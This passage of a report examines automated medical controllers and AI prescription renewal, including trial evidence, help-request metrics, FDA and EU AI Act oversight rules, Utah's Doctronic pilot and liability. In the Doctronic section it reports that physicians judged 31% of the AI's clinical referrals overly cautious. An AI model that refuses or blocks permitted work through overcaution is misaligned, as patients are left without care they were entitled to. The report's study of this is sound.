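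The team had planned to describe how well staff followed the assigned treatment, but the published results don't include how many overrides occurred or how long interruptions lasted. *CU Anschutz-Led Trial Finds AI System Improves Oxygen Delivery in Hospital Patients* (Kelley, 2026), an article from the lead university, credits the system in its subtitle with reducing clinicians' workload, but according to Critical Care Reviews, the trial didn't formally assess workload.

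A much smaller study is more useful to designers. *Evaluation of two SpO2 alarm strategies during automated FiO2 control* (Warakomska, Bachman and Wilinska, 2019) describes a study in Warsaw that alternated two alarm settings each day in 21 newborns on automatic oxygen. The tight setting sounded an alarm after saturation had been just outside the target range for 30 seconds. The loose setting allowed about two more percentage points in either direction and sounded after 90 seconds.

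Alarms fell from a median of 5.2 an hour on the tight setting to 1.6 on the loose one, and time at dangerous oxygen levels stayed at a fraction of 1% on both. Staff adjusted the oxygen by hand only about twice a day, so most alarms, up to 125 a day on the tight setting, didn't lead to a change in oxygen, though some may have prompted a nurse to move the sensor or rouse the baby. Of the 14 episodes of very high oxygen lasting three minutes or more, 11 were on the loose setting. If the episodes were independent, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 6% of the time, so the loose setting needs a larger test.

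### Blood-pressure drugs and anaesthesia

The blood-pressure trials are too small to settle whether automated control is safe. The six trials reviewed by Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues had 18 to 53 patients each. The risk of major adverse events with automated control was 0.73 times the risk with manual control, but the confidence interval ran from 0.15 to 3.44, so automated control might prevent most of these events or more than triple them. All the pooled results on blood-pressure control came from patients during or after surgery, apart from a small trial in severe brain injury.

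Later trials may have the same gap. *Development and evaluation of an automated phenylephrine delivery system* describes a randomised trial of another drug that raises blood pressure. The trial excluded people with significant heart disease and those having heart surgery. This was a sensible precaution in an early trial, but it also removed many patients whose blood pressure might have responded unexpectedly.

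APSF's *Closed loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia* summarises a meta-analysis in which automatic control increased time in the target range of the brain-wave index by 17.6%. Patients spent less time too deeply anaesthetised, without spending more time too lightly anaesthetised. *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children*, a trial of 120 children, also found that automatic control performed better.

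An automatic system can work correctly while another part of the anaesthetic is off target. In *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration*, a trial of an automatic opioid infusion during burn surgery, the brain-wave index was on target 37% of the time with the machine and 43% without it. Patients in both groups were too deeply anaesthetised about half the time. A controller with access to that index should alert a clinician when the index stays out of range, even if the cause is a drug it doesn't control.

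The table shows how much the published accounts of the main trials reveal about asking.

| Trial | Requests or alarms | Overrides | Missed unsafe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTiVE | No count | Time in the assigned mode, without reasons for leaving it | No count |
| Oxygen for premature infants | No count | No count | No count; four software incidents |
| SAVE-O2 AI | No count | No count | No count; one incident with a poor signal |
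| Blood-pressure review | Not among its outcomes | Not among its outcomes | Not among its outcomes |
| Warakomska and colleagues | 1.6 or 5.2 an hour | About two manual changes a day | No count; time at extreme oxygen levels |

### The measures to demand

Time on target, the usual measure in these trials, can hide serious failures. Two machines might each keep blood pressure in range for 95% of a day, even if one allows 72 one-minute dips and the other a single collapse lasting 72 minutes.

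A hospital or regulator should ask for six other measures. In this illustrative example, a noradrenaline controller runs for 500 patient-days (a patient-day is one patient treated for one day) and makes 186 requests for help. Reviewers find 40 unsafe episodes, and the controller had asked for help in 36 of them.

| Measure | Definition | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Missed unsafe cases | Unsafe episodes with no request, or one too late to act on, as a share of all unsafe episodes | 4 with no request and 4 late, out of 40 (20%) |
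| False requests per patient-day | Requests with no unsafe episode, divided by patient-days | 150 ÷ 500 = 0.3 |
| Warning time | From the request to when harm would begin | Median 12 minutes; shortest tenth under 3 |
| Response time | From the request to a clinician's first action | Median 2 minutes; slowest tenth over 6 |
| Correct action after a request | Requests about unsafe episodes that led to the right treatment in time, as a share of all such requests | 27 of 36 (75%) |
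| Harm while waiting | Injuries, or time at a dangerous level, between the request and the action | No injuries; 50 minutes in total below 55 mmHg |

Only 27 of the 40 patients in danger, or 68%, got the right help in time. The machine asked for help in 90% of unsafe cases, and staff acted correctly after 75% of those requests. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the 90% and a hospital could truthfully report the 75%, but patients need the machine to ask and staff to act correctly.

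Testers should compare the warning and response times for each request, because a six-minute response to a three-minute warning is too late even though the median times look comfortable. If someone prevented the harm, testers can't observe when it would have begun, so they have to estimate this from simulations or similar untreated cases.

Reviewers should agree on what counts as unsafe before the test begins, and judge each episode without knowing whether the system requested help. They also have to examine periods without requests to find missed cases. An override does not prove that the system was wrong. Some requests classified as false will turn out to be useful, as some of ICUGuardian's unmatched alerts may have been.

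### Why 300 cases without a miss are not many

Suppose a manufacturer tests a device on 300 independent unsafe cases and it asks for help in every one. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A device with a true miss rate of 1% would catch all 300 unsafe cases, and so pass this test, about one time in 20 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%). At the usual 95% confidence level, a pass therefore rules out miss rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. When a test of n unsafe cases finds no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3 ÷ n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

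In the earlier example of a 20-bed unit with about six unsafe decisions a day, a 1% miss rate would mean one miss every 17 days. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without a miss. A single miss in 300 cases raises the upper limit on the miss rate to about 1.6%.

All 300 cases must be unsafe episodes, because patients who stayed safe provide no evidence about misses. At the rate in the noradrenaline example, collecting that many would take 3,750 patient-days.

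The test episodes must also be independent. If the 300 episodes come from 30 patients, with ten nearly identical episodes each, the test provides little more information than 30 cases, and the upper limit on the failure rate is close to 10%. Similarly, if all 15 nurses in a usability test respond correctly, the true failure rate among similar nurses could still be as high as 18%.

Simulation can produce 100,000 unsafe cases overnight, but any limit calculated from them applies only to the simulator's patients. Simulation is better for finding weaknesses, and real cases are better for estimating how often those weaknesses matter.

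### What the event log should contain

Many failures will be too rare to appear before release, so the device has to keep a record that lets people find them later. The FDA suggests logging mode changes, clinicians' interventions, the system's variables and settings, the number of adjustments, everything users enter, and anything else needed to find the cause of a failure.

To study requests for help, a hospital would also need a log of each signal's quality, the software version, the machine's estimate of its own uncertainty, and the limit or threshold that triggered the message. It should then show who received the request, who accepted it, when someone arrived, what they did and how the patient responded. Clinicians who override the machine will give a reason more often if they can pick from a short list on the screen than if they have to fill in a blank box.

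The log also has to cover the times when the system didn't request help. If it saves data only around requests, nobody can reconstruct a case where the system should have requested help but didn't. The devices' clocks need to match too. If the pump's clock runs three minutes ahead of the phone system's, a response that took two minutes will appear to have come a minute before the request.

### Watching for changes in patients and practice

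A device that passed every test can become less reliable without any change to its software, for example if the hospital opens a transplant unit, adopts a new blood-pressure target or buys different sensors. The FDA recommends that manufacturers have a process for noticing changes to other companies' components and to the drugs their devices deliver. It also advises them to check recalls and incident reports for any component already on sale.

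If a machine asks for help whenever the oximeter signal is poor, a technician who shortens the sensor's averaging time could cause it to make many more requests about the same babies. In the study of signal loss in premature infants, the signal was poor for a median of 5% of the time (72 minutes a day) when the oximeter averaged readings over two seconds, and 1% (14 minutes) when it averaged them over eight.

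A weekly count can reveal such changes. At the rate in the noradrenaline example, a 20-bed unit would get about 52 requests a week. If requests arrive independently, the standard deviation is about √52, or 7, and almost every week should fall between 30 and 74. Requests from the same patient tend to cluster, so the real range will be wider. A jump to 100 or a drop to 15 needs an explanation. The drop might mean calmer patients, but it could also mean that the machine has become overconfident or that messages aren't getting through.

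Counts of requests for help won't reveal every change, so the hospital should also track overrides, how far patients' responses differ from predictions, and the share of patients unlike those in the original tests.

### Reviewing overrides and incidents

For each override it reviews, a hospital should decide whether the machine was wrong, the clinician was wrong or both choices were reasonable. If most overrides come from one group, such as patients with kidney failure, the machine may need a new entry criterion. If most come from one shift, training or staffing may be the problem. Every serious injury or death during automatic treatment needs a prompt review, even if the machine seems to have worked properly.

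Finding missed cases is harder because nothing marks them in the log. Suppose reviewers examine 300 random patient-hours in which the system made no request, and find no missed cases. The rate could still be 1% an hour. A full 20-bed unit has 480 patient-hours a day, so the system could be missing almost five cases a day. In the noradrenaline example, the machine missed four cases in 12,000 hours, and a random sample of 300 hours would probably contain none of them.

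Reviewers will find more misses by looking where they are likely, such as in the hours before a cardiac arrest, a sudden switch to manual control or a doubling of the dose. They can't estimate the overall miss rate from this sample, because it was chosen to include the worst hours. Also reviewing a smaller random sample helps catch kinds of failure that nobody thought to look for.

Each confirmed miss should become a permanent test case. When the manufacturer changes the software or retrains a learned policy, it should repeat the simulations and fault tests on the new version, along with these cases. After a larger change, such as a new drug or patient group, the new version should also go through silent running before it treats anyone.

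## What regulators require and who is responsible

Regulators decide which of these tests a manufacturer must show them before selling a device. The rules in the United States and Europe cover the design of closed-loop devices in some detail but leave most of the thresholds to the manufacturer. They settle much less about who is liable when a request for help fails.

### The FDA's closed-loop guidance

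The FDA issued draft guidance on closed-loop devices in December 2021 and the final version on 29 September 2023. It covers machines that automatically adjust anaesthetics, ventilation, oxygen, blood-pressure drugs, insulin or body temperature. The guidance is not binding, and the word "should" in it indicates a recommendation. Manufacturers can take a different approach if it satisfies the law. They also decide which recommendations fit their device and justify the choice in their application.

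The law behind the guidance is binding, however. Manufacturers must give reasonable assurance that their devices are safe and effective, so a manufacturer that leaves out a fallback mode would have to persuade the agency's reviewers another way. A revised regulation on manufacturers' quality systems, based on the international standard ISO 13485, also took effect on 2 February 2026.

The guidance gives no specific advice on machine learning, so manufacturers are meant to discuss a learned controller's design and test plan with the agency through its Q-Submission process, a formal way to get feedback before applying. This is sensible while so few learned controllers exist, because rules written for the first device might not suit the second. But it leaves hospitals with no published limit on how often a learned policy may fail to recognise an unfamiliar patient.

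### What IEC 60601-1-10 adds

IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for closed-loop controllers in medical equipment, sets requirements for how manufacturers develop them, from analysis and design to checking that the finished controller works. It supplements the general safety standard for electrical medical devices, as IEC 60601-1-8 does for alarms. The FDA guidance refers manufacturers to the 2020 edition for further definitions and for examples of what does and does not count as closed-loop control.

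Conforming to the standard is a recognised way for a manufacturer to show that it developed the controller methodically. The standard applies to many kinds of treatment, so it can't specify the maximum rate for noradrenaline or the probability of error at which a pump should call a doctor. A buyer therefore still needs the miss rate and response times for the particular device.

### AI-enabled devices and software that only advises

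The FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025, and LaRocco and colleagues still described it as a draft in 2026. The guidance acknowledges that such devices have a range of decision-making roles, but assumes that they rely on a person "to interpret the AI outputs and ultimately make clinical decisions". That assumption is much better suited to a program that recommends a dose than to a pump that has already given it.

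LaRocco and colleagues also object that the draft concentrates on evidence about the model as a whole, such as its average accuracy and its results in different groups of patients. They call this documentation transparency. They also want inferential transparency, a record of the reasoning and confidence behind each decision. Without that record, it could be impossible to work out why a device doubled one patient's dose, even if its average results were excellent.

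In January 2026, the FDA issued new guidance on clinical decision support, meaning software that helps clinicians decide. Under US law, some of this software is not a medical device, provided that a clinician can independently review the basis for its advice. According to LaRocco and colleagues, the new guidance makes this distinction clearer and leaves autonomous software under FDA regulation. A closed-loop controller doesn't qualify for the exemption, because it reads signals from the patient and changes the treatment itself. A company might first sell the same dosing policy as an adviser, but having a busy nurse approve its recommendations every five minutes would be a weak basis for calling it advice.

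### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union regulates medical devices under its Medical Device Regulation, and the AI Act adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that AI-enabled medical devices keep this classification under the amendments agreed in 2026.

The Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs, and its recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A learned heparin policy would clearly be covered, while a controller that follows a written dosing table probably would not. Controllers that adapt a model of the body to each patient could be argued either way, but device law applies to all three types of system.

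Article 14 requires the provider, usually the manufacturer, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to override it or stop it in a safe state. The safe state matters for noradrenaline because a stop button that simply cut off the drug could kill the patient.

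Article 26 covers the organisations that use these systems. According to Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) in *The EU AI Act*, hospitals must follow the manufacturer's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and make sure that any input data they control are suitable. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Authority and support are the harder requirements to meet. A nurse who has completed the training but needs a doctor's permission to stop the controller lacks the authority to oversee it, and even a nurse who has that authority may lack the support if there are eleven other alarms to answer. Dennstädt and colleagues cite a survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act. Breaches of the high-risk rules can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

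### The date that now applies

Dennstädt and colleagues give August 2026 as the deadline for high-risk systems, but the EU has since postponed it. According to the law firm Cooley, the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, appeared on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. The European Parliament lists the new deadline as 2 August 2028 for AI built into products under EU safety law, the category for medical devices, and 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring.

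Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Articles 14 and 26. Neither article therefore binds the manufacturer or the hospital for these devices until August 2028. That date could change, and so could the legal framework. Taylor Wessing describes a European Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make device law the main framework for medical AI. Hospitals buying a ventilator now will probably still be using it in 2028, so it would be prudent to ask the manufacturer how staff can override it and what it logs.

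### Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

Utah has stretched these rules the furthest for drug decisions. On 6 January 2026, the state agreed to let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. The terms are in the state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

The AI in Utah's experiment may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) counts 192 permitted drugs. Most are for long-term conditions, but they include the blood thinner apixaban and flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, so a wrong renewal would not always be trivial.

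A patient first proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle. The system checks a national prescription network for a more recent dose. It then asks about the condition being treated, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests that are due. If everything fits the guidelines, it approves the renewal.

The AI must pass the case to a physician if it finds conflicting information (such as a newer prescription with a different dose) or signs of a complication from the drug, or if the case is too complex. The agreement calls the complexity limits "predetermined safety thresholds", but its escalation rules give no figures for them. Patients and the pharmacist who receives the renewal can ask for a physician at any point.

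Physicians also review cases that the AI did not pass on, in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Review by a physician |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5 to 10% of renewals each month |

This structure is good because it starts with full protection and removes it in steps. But 250 patients may include very few unsafe renewals. If 2% of requests were unsafe to renew, the first phase would contain about five. A system that missed 45% of unsafe requests would still catch all five about one time in 20.

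The second phase may also be weaker than the agreement requires. Under the agreement, a physician would eventually review every unsafe renewal among those 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in that phase. If the sample is random, nine out of ten unsafe renewals would go unreviewed.

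### Results and present status

Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

The 97% figure measures agreement rather than patient outcomes, and it is inflated because the AI had two chances to find a physician who agreed with it. The physicians also worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the physician might have no way to notice.

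The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases. When it referred a case for clinical reasons, physicians agreed 69% of the time and considered the other referrals overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of the company, said the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. That would save physicians time but could also let unsafe renewals through, and agreement rates from a few hundred patients can't show how many.

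About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit yet. The company had rated its disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that an independent evaluation had begun and that one drug had come off the list.

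In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and it called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. The two sides have since formed a joint working group.

Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, so the AI had not issued any renewals solely on its own authority. The 12-month agreement expires in early January 2027 unless the state extends it.

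Utah has widened the experiment. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, lists pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI alongside Doctronic's, and reports that two large health systems have signed on. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reports that the new projects include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) describes the acne project as the first state-regulated route for an AI to issue initial prescriptions, not just renewals, but doctors must review every case.

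Utah can waive its own rules but not the FDA's, so the federal question remains unresolved. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. The agency could reverse this decision not to act, which is not a finding that the system is safe.

### H.R. 238

H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would go further than Utah. The bill, introduced by Representative David Schweikert, would let an AI system qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the FDA approved, cleared or authorised it. LaRocco and colleagues describe the bill in their abstract as authorising AI to prescribe, but it is only a proposal and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

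The bill would determine who may prescribe, but it would not set a confidence threshold or specify when the system must call a physician. Those safeguards would have to come from the FDA or the states. An infusion controller doesn't need the bill because a doctor has already ordered the drug and the target, and the device adjusts the rate within that order.

### Why a renewal is not an infusion

Success in Utah would be poor evidence for letting a learned policy control a pump, because the two tasks differ in almost every respect that determines when a machine should ask for help.

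| | Renewing a prescription | Controlling an infusion |
|---|---|---|
| What the machine decides | Whether a patient continues a drug at the same dose | A new dose, often every few minutes or seconds |
| If it declines | The patient usually has time to see a doctor | The drug is still running, or has stopped |
| Time for a clinician to respond | Usually hours or days | Sometimes about a minute |
| Other checks before harm | The pharmacist and the patient | Dose limits, and whoever is near the bed |
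| Source of information | Patient's answers, photographs and records | Sensors that can fail without warning |

Utah's first phase would also be impossible to copy for a controller that makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day. Reviewing each decision in advance for 250 patients, treated for a day each, would require 72,000 approvals. Supervision could still be removed in stages. An infusion trial might begin with someone at the bedside for every patient, and move that person further away only after the device had detected enough real emergencies.

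### Who is responsible when a request fails

In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health-law professor Michelle Mello says US courts have not worked out who is liable for decisions like these, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy that covers its AI. The Utah agreement makes the company fully responsible for monitoring and running the system, and leaves injured patients free to sue. It also requires the company to protect the state bodies involved from claims arising from its work. It does not divide the blame between the company and a physician who approves a bad renewal.

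A bedside device's request for help can fail because the device never sends it, sends it too late, or sends it to someone who does nothing. The table lists facts that would support holding each party responsible.

| Failure | Manufacturer | Hospital | Clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never sent | No trigger covered a foreseeable problem | It allowed use on patients outside the operating limits | Skipped a scheduled examination |
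| Sent too late | Detection took longer than the manual stated | Nobody could arrive within the time budget | Accepted the request and then delayed without good reason |
| Ignored | Most requests were false, or the message was unclear | Too few staff, or the message went to someone off duty | Had a clear request, enough time and the authority to act |

The case for holding the clinician responsible is that the clinician is closest to the patient. A doctor who starts automatic treatment is still the patient's doctor and can examine the patient or switch the machine off at any time. If the law excused clinicians whenever a machine was in control, they would have less reason to keep watching it.

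Hospitals choose the device, which patients it is used on, how many staff are on duty and where the alarms go. A nurse can't fix a rota that leaves one person covering twelve beds. A hospital can also see a pattern of late responses across many shifts, while a clinician sees only one shift at a time.

The manufacturer chooses the triggers and is the only party that can correct them in every hospital at once. It also knows the most about how often the device fails to request help. When no request arrives, the argument for holding the manufacturer responsible is usually the strongest of the three, because neither the hospital nor the nurse could have responded to a request that was never sent.

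### Blame without control

LaRocco and colleagues warn that autonomous systems can leave clinicians answering for actions they had no real means of checking. This could happen with the slowly bleeding patient described earlier, whose blood pressure barely moved while the noradrenaline dose quadrupled. Without a trigger for a rising dose, the system would not have alerted the nurse. An investigator reading the log the next day would already know where to look, so the danger would seem obvious as the dose climbed from 10 am, and they might ask why nobody noticed.

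An ignored request may be no easier to judge. If 11 out of 12 alerts are false, as in the earlier example of a 20-bed unit, a nurse who is slow to answer the sixtieth of the day is reacting to a pattern of alerts that the manufacturer designed and the hospital accepted. The investigation should therefore consider the false-alert rate, although a high rate doesn't excuse someone who read a clear warning and walked away.

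US law can make the imbalance worse. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state-law claims over the design or labelling of devices that have gone through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. A patient injured by such a device may find it easier to sue the hospital or the doctor than the manufacturer, even if the design was the main cause. By contrast, a new European product liability directive, due to apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, covers software and makes it easier for courts to presume a defect in technically complex cases.

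LaRocco and colleagues propose dividing responsibility according to the kind of uncertainty. Under their proposal, the clinician bears more responsibility if several treatments were defensible and the clinician chose one, and the developer bears more if the system acted despite having seen too few similar patients. Clinicians in their survey accepted more responsibility when the AI had passed the case to them for review.

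The principle is attractive, but the developer's own software would label the uncertainty, so the company could reduce its liability by classing doubtful cases as matters of clinical judgement. An independent reviewer would need access to the training data to check whether the patient really was unlike the patients in it.

If responsibility passed to clinicians whenever a system asked for help, manufacturers would have an incentive to make it ask at the slightest doubt. That would protect the company but overwhelm the ward with requests. If responsibility never passed to clinicians, they would have less reason to respond. A fairer rule would transfer responsibility only when a request reaches someone with the time, information and authority to act on it. Until then, responsibility should stay with the manufacturer and the hospital, in proportion to what each controlled.

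A hospital can settle some questions of responsibility before it uses the system on patients. The purchase contract can state the longest detection time and the highest false-request rate that the manufacturer will guarantee, and how quickly the hospital commits to responding to requests. It should also give both sides, and an injured patient's representatives, access to the complete log. Such a contract can make it harder for either organisation to leave a nurse to explain a decision that the machine made, though it can't remove a patient's right to sue.
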